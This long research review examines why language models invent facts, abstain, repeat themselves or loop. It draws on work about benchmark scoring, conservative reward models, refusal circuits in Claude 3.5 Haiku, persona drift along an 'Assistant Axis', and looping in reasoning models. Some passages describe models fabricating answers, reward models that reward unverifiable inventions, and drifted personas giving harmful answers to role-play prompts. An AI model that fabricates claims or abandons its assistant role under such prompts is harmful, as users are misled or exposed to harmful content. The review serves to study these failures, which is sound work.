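Suppose two models take a test of 100 four-option questions and both know the answers to 60. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and scores 70 on average, with 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but they suspect it may still score admitting ignorance lower than a fair answer that includes made-up information.

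They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. Answering with a probability p of being right then earns

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, so the abstaining model still scores 60 and the guessing model drops to 40. With t = 0.9, it costs 9 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) The second reward that Kang and colleagues used corresponds to a target of 60%, since +2 and −3 are in the same ratio as +1 and −1.5.

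Kalai and colleagues want to add such targets to established benchmarks as well as to special hallucination tests, which they expect to have little influence if most other benchmarks still reward guessing. They also want the target stated explicitly, because a hidden penalty leaves the right level of caution unspecified. With a stated target, the same model can answer freely at t = 0 and more cautiously at t = 0.9.

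The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it only shows what would maximise a score, not how much of a model's behaviour comes from developers trying to raise benchmark scores. The paper includes no experiment in which changing the scoring made a model abstain more. The experiment on Llama 2 provides some of that evidence, since changing one reward was enough to change the default. But it was on a much smaller scale, and the reward acted directly on the model, while a public benchmark acts mostly through developers' choices.

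Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't always stop it from guessing. In tests from May 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots, running GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, for the title of his dissertation, and none got it right. A few questions about one person can't establish how often models invent answers, and newer models may behave differently. A useful measurement would report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a model can reduce its wrong answers just by refusing more often.

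### Where the guesses come from

Scoring can explain why developers don't train models to stop guessing, but the guessing starts in pretraining. When a text is about to give the birthday of someone the model has no information about, the best prediction spreads the probability over all 365 dates. That spread accurately reflects the model's uncertainty. But the model generates text by picking one date, which then reads as a statement of fact.

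Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors of this kind follow from fitting the training text well, even if that text contains no mistakes. They turn a language model into a classifier that judges a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and invalid statements. If a model can't tell real birthdays from false ones, the classifier is wrong about half the time, so almost every birthday the model writes will be wrong.

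For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, they derive a more specific bound. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact appearing only once, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many more remain unseen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, roughly a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will be new.

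In the paper's summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect base models (models with only pretraining) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound is close to 20% only when there is a lot of data. With m = 364 and δ = 0, it is about 18% for 100 million examples, but only about 8% for one million.

The theorem does not imply that every model makes errors, because it includes a term, δ, that measures a kind of miscalibration. A model that always says "I don't know" never states a false birthday, but it predicts ordinary text very badly, so its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid them by saying "I don't know" to everything else. Under the theorem, errors result from pretraining, and later training can change the model's default answer if the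 model is allowed to lose some calibration.

### Reward models have defaults too

Developers often can't check every answer during reinforcement learning, so they train a reward model to predict how good an answer is. Like a language model, the reward model still has to give a prediction when it lacks the knowledge to judge.

Kang and colleagues trained reward models to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. The familiar training examples were half correct and half wrong. When the unfamiliar training examples were all correct, the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers drifted towards 1, whether or not those answers were right. When the unfamiliar training examples were all wrong, the scores drifted towards 0.

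Overestimating the reward for a claim seems likely to do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a language model is writing a biography and earns +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. It should include a claim only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. If the reward model treats every claim it can't check as true, each invention it can't check earns +2, and the language model learns to invent more. If the reward model treats those claims as false, the language model loses some true claims but learns to leave out doubtful ones.

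Kang and colleagues designed "conservative" reward models, which give low scores to unfamiliar claims. They have a pretrained model write answers, label those answers for accuracy, and use them to train a reward model that starts from the same pretrained model. The method works because the model that writes the answers and the reward model have the same gaps in their knowledge. When both lack knowledge of a film, the written claims about it are mostly false and the reward model can't check them, so it learns that claims it can't check are usually false. If a model with more knowledge had written the training answers, many of those claims would have been true and the reward model would have learned the opposite.

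The tests covered short biographies and plots of books and films. The standard reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, and the conservative one learned from answers by Llama 2 7B. The table shows the average share of facts that were true, as judged by FActScore, an automated fact-checking tool.

| | Fine-tuning on examples only | Plus reinforcement learning, standard reward model | Plus reinforcement learning, conservative reward model |
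|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward wrote at least as many true facts as the one with ordinary fine-tuning and far fewer false ones, so its higher share of true facts was not just a result of writing less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The other model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is wrong about the format but much closer.

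The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the low default. The conservative reward model was also trained on answers much more like those it later scored, since a version of Llama 2 wrote both. It might have been more accurate for that reason alone. The training labels and the final scores also both came from FActScore, so the models may have learned some of its mistakes. A cleaner test would train two reward models on Llama 2's own answers and change only the labels on the unfamiliar ones.

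### Declining as the starting state

These experiments show what a model does by default but not what happens inside it. In 2025, Anthropic studied the internal workings of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that they could link to a concept ("features") and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

Researchers found that Claude declines to answer by default. They had expected that a model might answer by default and hold back when it noticed a gap in its knowledge. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the text is formatted as a conversation between a person and the assistant. Another group, for unfamiliar names, seems to be active whenever a name appears. If Claude recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, which allows Claude to answer.

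For example, the researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. They had picked an unknown name, and Claude said it couldn't find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive and Claude answered "basketball".

They then changed the features directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features for Batkin made Claude name a sport, apparently at random (once it was chess). Weakening them for Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. This is better evidence than a correlation, but activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many of the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

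The mechanism also explains why Claude sometimes invents an answer when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised his name, and they suppressed the refusal. When the researchers weakened those features enough, Claude declined. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the features stayed inactive and Claude said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

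If misfires like this are common, a model with this mechanism should make up answers most often about people it has heard of but knows little about. It should do better on people it knows well, because it has the answer, and on people it has never heard of, because it declines to answer. By contrast, the Llama 2 model that had learned to answer everything did worse and worse as questions became less familiar. So wrong answers can rise steadily with unfamiliarity or peak in the middle, depending on what the model learned to do by default.

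Claude 3.5 Haiku can decline a question about someone it doesn't know without detecting the gap in its knowledge, because the refusal is already active and nothing turns it off. To answer a question, the model must first turn the refusal off. Admitting ignorance is therefore simpler than answering, but only because fine-tuning had already built the refusal.

### Leaving the assistant behind

The refusal depends on the conversation format. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without that format, it continued with "Pickleball". A base model would do much the same, since such a sentence normally ends with a sport. Fine-tuning had added a new default for conversations and left the old behaviour unchanged elsewhere.

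It would be worrying if unusual conversations could also bring the old behaviour back. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, persona drift, in which a chatbot stops acting like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions while playing up to 275 roles, such as a bard, a reviewer or a ghost. They averaged each model's internal activity for each role and for its ordinary answers. The difference between the ordinary average and the average over all roles gave a direction, the "Assistant Axis", along which they could measure how assistant-like any reply was.

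They then had other AI models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. In coding and writing conversations, the models stayed within the assistant's normal range. When the simulated users discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own awareness, the models moved much further away. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

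The drift was mostly not gradual. The user's latest message predicted much of where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of how far it would move from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept models close to the assistant. Models moved away when users made emotional disclosures, asked them to describe their inner experience, or asked them to write in a particular voice.

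Drift from the assistant makes harmful answers more likely. When Lu and colleagues had a model adopt a role and then asked a harmful question, models further from the assistant gave harmful answers more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since a demon was more harmful than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

To prevent drift, researchers set a minimum for a model's position on the assistant axis. Whenever the model's internal activity fell below the minimum, they added just enough of the assistant direction to bring it back. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to exploit role-playing, without lowering the models' overall scores on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

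Some evidence suggests that drift brings out behaviour left over from pretraining. In Gemma 2, the main directions along which roles differ were nearly identical before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to have erased the characters other than the assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models along the Assistant Axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. They conclude that fine-tuning moves models towards one region of the space of roles but "only loosely tethers them to it".

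However, even if a character was available after pretraining, the base model might not have produced it in the same conversation. One could test this by giving the base model the same transcripts and checking whether it assigns higher probability to the drifted replies than to typical assistant replies. It is also unclear whether unfamiliarity causes the drift. Emotional conversations may be rarer than coding questions in fine-tuning data, but Lu and colleagues didn't measure this, and requests to write in a certain voice are not unusual. The drift may instead occur because such messages prompt the model to take on another character.

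The experiments also don't establish whether a drifted model stops admitting ignorance, though one result hints that it might. Qwen normally says that it is a language model even when a prompt calls it an economist, but when Lu and colleagues pushed it away from the assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. However, they did this by changing its internal activity directly, and making up a birthplace for a character doesn't show that the model lacked knowledge.

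### Earlier behaviour need not be simpler

If unusual conversations do bring back what a model learned in pretraining, its response to a question about an unknown person would usually become more complex, even though the model would have lost the refinements of fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model's "I don't know" is short and hardly depends on the question. The pretrained model might instead invent a life story, which takes longer to describe, depends on clues such as the nationality of the name and the style of website the prompt seems to come from, and draws on much more of what the model has learned. The pretrained model's behaviour is therefore more complex in its output and in its dependence on the input, and probably in the computation it needs.

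Image classifiers learn crude rules early in a single stage of training. Pretraining is a complete stage that comes early in a chatbot's training, and by the end of it the model can imitate scientists, poets and liars. Fine-tuning then narrows that range.

Returning to an earlier stage of training can have opposite effects in the same model, depending on the stage. A chatbot that returned to the end of pretraining would tend to make things up, while one that returned to the beginning would tend to repeat itself, as the early Pythia checkpoints did.

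## Repetition, degenerate text and invention

Early checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B mostly repeat themselves when they run out of facts, and later ones invent more. Ivgi and colleagues see this as one instance of a general rule that language models have three fallbacks under epistemic uncertainty. From simplest to most complex, these are sequence repetition, degenerate text and hallucination. An example of degenerate text is a list of web addresses that differ only in their last few letters.

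They claim that models that are larger, trained for longer or instruction-tuned use more complex fallbacks. They also claim that within a single text, as a model keeps writing and its uncertainty grows, it moves from hallucination to degenerate text and then to repetition. Together, the claims suggest that a model uses the most complex fallback it can manage and drops to a simpler one when that fails.

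The evidence for the first claim is fairly good for the models tested. The second claim is harder to establish because several things besides uncertainty change as a text gets longer.

### Asking for 25 colours

Most of the experiments use 95 questions about common knowledge. A typical prompt reads "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by "1." to start the list. The rings have five colors, so 20 of the 25 lines have no right answer. According to the appendix, no question has more than 10 right answers, but the limit given in the main text is 15.

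Ivgi and colleagues also used 100 harder list questions based on Wikipedia, and a version of these questions with invented names. To study ordinary prose, they had models write biographies of 125 people, 25 from each of five levels of popularity.

Each item in a list was labelled as correct, hallucinated or repeated. Only an item's first appearance can be correct or hallucinated, and every later one is a repetition, so the hallucination count is the number of different wrong answers. Suppose a model lists the five colours of the Olympic rings and then alternates between orange and purple for 20 more lines. It gets 5 correct answers, 2 hallucinations and 18 repetitions, even though all 20 of those lines are wrong.

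*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that repetition can also distort a count of false statements that includes every repeat. If a text names the five true colours 19 times each and five false ones once each, 5% of its statements are false when repeats are counted, and 50% are false when each different statement is counted once.

The models came from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Pythia gives the cleanest comparison across sizes because its eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, learned from the same data in the same way. Unless stated otherwise, the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

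### Stronger models invent more

Larger Pythia models produced more correct answers, more hallucinations and fewer repetitions. OLMo and Llama 2 showed the same trend. On the questions about invented people, hallucinations rose from about 15% of answers in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

In the biographies, larger Pythia models made more claims, and a larger share of them were false. This happened at every level of popularity, even for the most famous people, so it wasn't limited to people the models knew almost nothing about.

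Longer pretraining had a similar effect to increasing model size in both Pythia and OLMo. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also reduced repetition and increased hallucination. The change was larger in OLMo and Llama than in Dolly, a tuned version of Pythia which had less instruction tuning.

Because asking for 25 colours in the Olympic rings is unrealistic, Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompt, leaving "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:". Larger models still invented more than smaller ones and rarely changed the subject. Even without a number, the models were under some pressure to continue, because pretrained models often learn from sequences of a fixed length and rarely produce the token that ends a text.

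Part of the trade-off between repetition and hallucination is arithmetic. If a model fills all 25 lines, the three counts must add up to 25. Once it has listed the five ring colours, every remaining line is either a repetition or a hallucination, so fewer of one means more of the other. This doesn't explain why larger models produce more different wrong colours before they start repeating. They may treat more colours as plausible.

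### What sampling changes

Greedy decoding makes repetition especially likely, because a model in a loop stays there as long as the next token of the loop remains the most probable one. Most chatbots instead sample from the probabilities at some temperature τ, which means dividing the logits by τ before the softmax. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 1, the first has a probability of about 99.8% at τ = 0.5, 95% at τ = 1 and 82% at τ = 2.

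If a model gives a probability of 99% to each token that continues a loop, greedy decoding never leaves the loop. With sampling, the chance of still being in the loop is about 37% after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500.

Ivgi and colleagues found that higher temperatures made Pythia models repeat themselves less and hallucinate more. Top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p, had the same effect. At a temperature of 0.5, larger models still hallucinated more than smaller ones.

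On the rings prompt, the increase in hallucinations again follows almost from logic alone, because randomness can push a model out of a loop but can't supply a sixth ring colour. The practical concern is still reasonable, since a reader notices "purple, purple, purple" at once but may miss one false title among several real ones. A developer who measured only repetition would record the higher temperature as an improvement.

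### The order within one list

Ivgi and colleagues looked at the order of the labels in each list. They report that "almost without exception" a model first gives all the correct answers it can, then hallucinates, then repeats. For example, one list of 25 planets starts with the eight real ones, continues with Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then cycles through the last four.

Even the examples in the appendix include exceptions. One list of halogens begins with cesium and neon, which are not halogens. Chlorine, which is a halogen, appears only after sulfur and phosphorus.

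They measured the order with a statistic called ShiftScore. It assigns 3 to a correct answer, 2 to a hallucination and 1 to a repetition, and then computes

ShiftScore = (number of neighbouring pairs with fᵢ₊₁ ≥ fᵢ) / (n − 1)

where fᵢ is the label of item i and n is the length of the list. As printed, the inequality runs the wrong way. The numbers should *fall* in the order they describe, but the formula rewards pairs in which they rise or stay level. This is probably a misprint for ≤, but neither version measures direction well. Consider a rings list with 5 correct colours, 5 hallucinations and 15 repetitions:

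| Order of the labels | Score with ≥, as printed | Score with ≤ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, hallucinated, repeated | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Hallucinated, correct, repeated | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Random shuffle, on average | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the labels are arranged in three solid blocks, most neighbouring labels are equal. Comparing neighbours with ≤ counts these equal pairs as correctly ordered, so any order of the blocks scores far above a random shuffle. A model that gave all its false colours before its true ones would still score 0.96.

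Ivgi and colleagues used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by rank, to compare each model's scores with the average scores of random orderings. The p-value was below 10⁻⁸ for all 14 models in all three settings. They also report that the U-statistic was always positive, but this doesn't show which scores were higher. U, as usually defined, counts the pairs in which a score from one set is higher than a score from the other, so it can't be negative. It indicates a direction only when it is above or below half the number of pairs. The test is good evidence that labels come in blocks, but much weaker evidence for the order of the blocks.

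The labelling rule also pushes repetitions towards the end, since the first item can never be a repetition. If a program with no memory picked each colour at random from the same ten, its second line would be a repetition 10% of the time, its tenth line 61% of the time and its last line 92% of the time. By these labels it would "shift" from new answers to repetition, even though its behaviour never changed. The significance test allows for this if Ivgi and colleagues shuffled the items and then labelled them again, because the shuffled lists would have the same tendency, but not if they shuffled the labels themselves. A program like this one would make a better comparison than a random shuffle.

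### Degenerate text as a middle stage

ShiftScore has no label for degenerate text, so the significance test can't show that such text comes between hallucination and repetition. That part of the claim depends on individual examples and on a second statistic, DiversityScore, which is the number of different tokens in a text divided by its length. A repeating ten-token phrase scores 0.1 after 100 tokens and 0.02 after 500.

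Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens almost always scored above 0.6. The models' biographies became repetitive much faster, and the weaker models' scores fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. Llama 3 8B did slightly better, but its score also kept falling as the text got longer. Ivgi and colleagues conclude that models become repetitive gradually rather than suddenly.

The gradual decline seems real, but DiversityScore doesn't distinguish between the three fallbacks. The score falls both when a model repeats itself word for word and when it rewords the same claim with a small vocabulary. Human writing also reuses words such as "the", so the comparison with Wikipedia matters more than the score itself.

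It is also unclear whether uncertainty causes the decline. According to the paper's text, these biographies were of very well-known people, chosen because models should be *least* uncertain about them, but according to the plot's caption, they were of rare ones. If the text is right, diversity fell sharply for the people the models should have known most about.

One printed biography, of the actress Elsa Pataky by Llama 3 8B, shows that the stages can overlap. The model makes several true claims, gets some film dates and roles wrong, returns to true claims about her marriage and birthplace, and then invents details about her parents. Later it describes the same films again in new words before looping. The automatic labels are unreliable when claims are reworded. "She has appeared in a number of films" is labelled as a new correct fact, though it repeats an earlier claim, and "The Orphanage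 is a film" is labelled correct the first time and hallucinated the second.

### Why copying is hard to stop

Repetition might come last for a simpler reason than rising uncertainty: a model that starts repeating itself tends not to stop.

Transformers learn to copy text well early in training. Olsson and others traced much of this ability to induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. After "orange, purple, orange", an induction head finds the first "orange" and raises the probability of "purple", the word that followed it. Each further cycle adds another example of the same pattern.

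*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Xu and others (not the group that studied extrapolation in ReLU networks) measured this feedback in 2022. They repeated a sentence more and more times in a text and recorded the probability of another repetition. That probability rose almost every time and levelled off at a high value. The effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops.

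*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity for degenerate text, meaning that the model assigned high probability to its own repetitions. A monitor that looks for uncertainty in the token probabilities would miss them.

With this feedback, a single accidental repetition could start a loop that greedy decoding never leaves. Almost any long text would then end in repetition. This would produce the regular order that Ivgi and colleagues report, but the order wouldn't show that repetition is the response to the *greatest* uncertainty.

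The same 2022 work introduced DITTO, a training method that teaches a model to give a sentence lower and lower probability each time it repeats. It greatly reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The training used artificial repetitive text, which presumably didn't teach the model any facts it lacked. So lacking knowledge doesn't by itself force a model to repeat itself, though a model trained this way might make things up more often instead.

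Other evidence suggests several causes. *DharmaOCR* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that degeneration has no single root cause. It lists decoding methods, repetitive training data and the models' internal workings. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that distinct mechanisms sustain repetition. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became milder as models grew and their instruction data improved, but returned with reasoning models.

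Models also repeat themselves when there is no fact to recall. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8% of the outputs models wrote when prompts didn't give them a topic. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. Lacking a topic could be called a kind of uncertainty, though it differs from the lack of knowledge that Ivgi and colleagues meant.

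### Running out, or just going on?

On the rings prompt, at least three things change together as the list gets longer. The model uses up the true answers, it has more text to take into account, and its own earlier mistakes become part of that text. Any of these could cause errors late in the list.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) treats facts exhaustion, long context and error propagation as separate hypotheses about why long answers contain false claims. It checked whether one false claim makes nearby claims more likely to be false. The correlation was slightly above zero for the next claim and not clearly different from zero after that, which counts against error propagation as the main cause.

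*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared short questions with long ones that asked for several specific facts. Models did worse on the long questions than on short questions about the same facts, and worse on facts that came later in the request. Running out of facts can't easily explain this, because every requested fact had an answer and the model couldn't choose the easy ones first. Unlike the study of response length, this work found that errors and successes carry over from one fact to the next. The study of response length let the model choose what to say and this one didn't, but it isn't clear that this difference explains the disagreement.

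For the rings, uncertainty also doesn't increase steadily with position. It might jump at line 6, where the true colours run out, but a model has no obvious reason to be more uncertain at line 20 than at line 8. When a question asks for the manga of Haru Tanemura, who is invented, the model knows as little about the subject on the first line as on the last. Ivgi and colleagues say that the order holds on every dataset. If these lists also move from invention to repetition, the cause must be something other than shrinking knowledge of the subject. The model may be running out of plausible inventions, or the loop may have had more chances to start.

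Comparing the same line in lists with different numbers of true answers could separate the explanations. If running out of true answers matters most, models should start inventing answers at line 6 for the Olympic rings but not for the countries of Africa. If length matters most, the errors should begin at about the same line in both lists.

### Who ranked the fallbacks?

Ivgi and colleagues ranked the three fallbacks by complexity without measuring it, then found that weaker models and earlier checkpoints use the lowest-ranked behaviours. If we call repetition simple because weak models do it, then "stronger models use more complex fallbacks" is true by definition.

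Repetition's place at the bottom has independent support, since repeated text has a short description and induction heads provide a fairly simple mechanism for it. The step from correct answers to hallucinations doesn't have the same support. "Green" and "purple" are equally complex answers to the question about the rings, but only green is in the rings. Likewise, when a model moves from Neptune to Pluto, its output becomes false without becoming simpler in any relevant sense. Making up convincing titles for an artist who doesn't exist may even take more computation than reciting a famous list.

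ShiftScore's numbers combine two scales, one for truth and one for novelty. Only the change from new answers to repeated ones is clearly a simplification, and the labelling rule and the feedback in copying would produce that change anyway.

If Ivgi and colleagues are right about how models compare, models fail in more elaborate ways as they improve, which is a further problem for the idea that failures are simple. A model may still do something simpler on unfamiliar inputs than it usually does, but that gives no reason to expect a strong model's failures to look simple to a person.

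The three fallbacks aren't the only possible ones. Earlier work by Nasr and others showed that some very unusual inputs make models recite their training data. Ivgi and colleagues looked for recited passages and found only common phrases of a few tokens. They suggest that recitation results from strange inputs rather than missing facts. If so, these two kinds of unfamiliarity lead to different failures in the same model.

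### Stopping instead

Models can also stop answering, which the scale does not include. A list that ends after five true colours shows none of the three fallbacks. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B often ended its list early or changed the subject. It gave fewer correct answers, repetitions and hallucinations than the version without instruction tuning, but hallucinations made up about the same share of the facts it gave. Fine-tuning can make a model decline by default.

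Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop. Some stopped slightly more often, while others filled in more of the list. To encourage pretrained models to stop, they put three short, complete lists before the question. Pythia and OLMo barely changed, but Llama 2 and Llama 3 moved on to a new topic much more often.

Pythia-410M nearly always wrote five items, often with repetitions, and then repeated the list indefinitely. The last of the three example lists, on vegetables in a Greek salad, has five items, so the model may just have copied its length. Reading the outputs revealed this pattern, whereas an automatic count of topic changes would have suggested that the model had learned to stop at the limit of its knowledge.

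### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer tests mostly measure invention and looping separately, so they can't show whether the order holds within one text. But much of their evidence suggests that stronger models invent less.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gave models long collections of documents and asked about entities that didn't appear in them. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Granite-4-Tiny, a small model, invented answers to 96.3% of these questions, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 did so for 30.4%. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that don't exist, Gemma 3 hallucinated 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. The average rate across models was 33.4% for questions about what a concept means and 16.2% for questions about whether it exists. A model can therefore have some of the information it needs to decline a question and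 still answer as if the concept were real.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared wrong answers with refusals on factual questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had hallucination rates of 98–99%, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had rates of 3–4%. Google's smaller Gemma models had rates of 89–97%, and Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%. A model's developer and generation seem to matter more here than its size.

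These results limit the first claim to models trained similarly to Pythia, but they don't directly contradict the Pythia results. When a small Pythia model doesn't invent, it usually repeats itself, while a small GPT-5 model usually refuses. Among today's chatbots, a stronger model might invent less because its developers taught it to refuse.

Refusals also make comparisons between models depend on how errors are counted. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models recommend software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of package mentions that were false (5.02%) but the lowest share of all outputs containing a false mention (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts.

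Repetition still occurs. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a loop by Gemini 2.5 Pro in the code editor Cursor, and describes such cases as uncommon in leading services. Inventions can be much harder to spot. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which asked 17 models for code involving things that don't exist or can't be done, gpt-oss 120B supported an answer with an invented quotation from an Intel manual. Some models hedged, saying something was wrong before going ahead anyway. Hedging accompanied 4% of the hallucinations by the two oldest models and 29% of those by the three models that hallucinated least. Across all 17, the link between hallucinating less and hedging more was moderate and uncertain (rank correlation −0.46, p = 0.06).

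## Loops and giving up in reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes a long chain of steps before it answers. On contest maths problems, some models repeat the same sentence until they hit their output limit. Missing facts can't explain this, because the question contains everything the model needs. On some very hard problems, models instead write less than they do on easier ones.

### How often reasoning models loop

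In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school maths contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 words or tokens) appeared at least 20 times. A much looser threshold mostly added false alarms, such as answers that kept using one long formula.

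The table shows how often two families of models looped with greedy decoding.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 76% (1.5B) | 49% (7B) | 37% (32B) |
| OpenThinker3 and its teacher, QwQ-32B | 30% (1.5B) | 10% (7B) | 4% (the teacher) |

The OpenThinker3 models learned by distillation, in which a student model trains on text that a teacher model wrote. A student that reproduced its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher. But the smaller student looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what the student learned are a key cause of looping.

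Most models also looped more on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped 51% of the time on the hardest third of problems and 13% of the time on the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it.

### A hard step forward and an easy step back

Suppose a teacher reaches a point in a proof where it takes the right next step with probability 0.8 and backtracks with probability 0.2. Greedy decoding would take the right step. Suppose also that a student can't tell that step from nine others, each of which is the right one in some other proof. Across the proofs the student confuses, the teacher backtracks 20% of the time and takes each of the ten forward steps 8% of the time. The student minimises its training loss by matching these frequencies,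 so under greedy decoding it backtracks, and if it then returns to a similar point, it backtracks again.

With n steps that look alike, each has probability 0.8/n, so backtracking becomes the most likely choice once n is more than 4. The same calculation makes the label frequencies a classifier's best constant answer, but here it applies only to the situations the student can't tell apart. Unlike a classifier's default, which affects one answer, this default leads the model back to the same decision.

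Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", although it doesn't require the student to have any attitude to risk. To test the idea, they trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters to navigate small graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a root, and five separate paths run from the root to five endpoints, one of which is the goal. The training examples are walks that step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

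The prompt lists every connection in the graph, which is enough to work out the right path. But earlier work found that transformers trained on next-token prediction fail to learn the choice at the root. A network that can't make this choice should give each path a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back.

The trained network did loop between the start and the root under greedy decoding. It reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, when picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. On graphs with shorter paths, where the right choice is easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained the networks after fixing a technical error.)

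Something similar seems to happen in real models. One AIME problem groups twelve letters into six alphabetised pairs and asks for the probability that the last pair contains G. The smaller OpenThinker3 model, the student, got stuck repeating that each word is a sorted pair. Its answer was cut off just before the final loop, and the student and its teacher each continued from there five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time, while the teacher never looped and sometimes reached the right answer.

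### Making the same mistake again

Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. In a second version of the graph task, each training walk follows a random path to its end and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each of the five paths a probability of 20% at the start, but the trained network slightly preferred some paths.

Such errors mattered mainly because they persisted from one visit to the next. The network's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, so greedy decoding often repeated a path instead of trying a different one. On average, the network went down its most-visited path nearly 12 times per test, and it found the goal in only 44% of tests.

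Copying could explain some of this, since the network's input includes the path it took last time. However, its second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding doesn't take the second choice, so there was no record of it to copy. Pipis and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards errors that are correlated over time.

Greedy decoding is also a poor fit for this version of the task, because it could make even a perfect learner loop. If all five paths have exactly the same probability, greedy decoding needs a rule to break the tie, and a rule such as "take the first" would repeat one path forever. When the researchers changed the training walks to favour paths not yet tried, the network never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

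The smaller OpenThinker3 model made a similar series of errors when counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, about six times. Unlike the model stuck on sorted pairs, it made progress on each attempt.

Once a loop starts, each repetition makes the next more probable, which helps to sustain the loop. In the graph task, one looping walk per thousand training examples was enough to make the probability of jumping back rise towards 1 as a loop continued.

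### What a higher temperature changes

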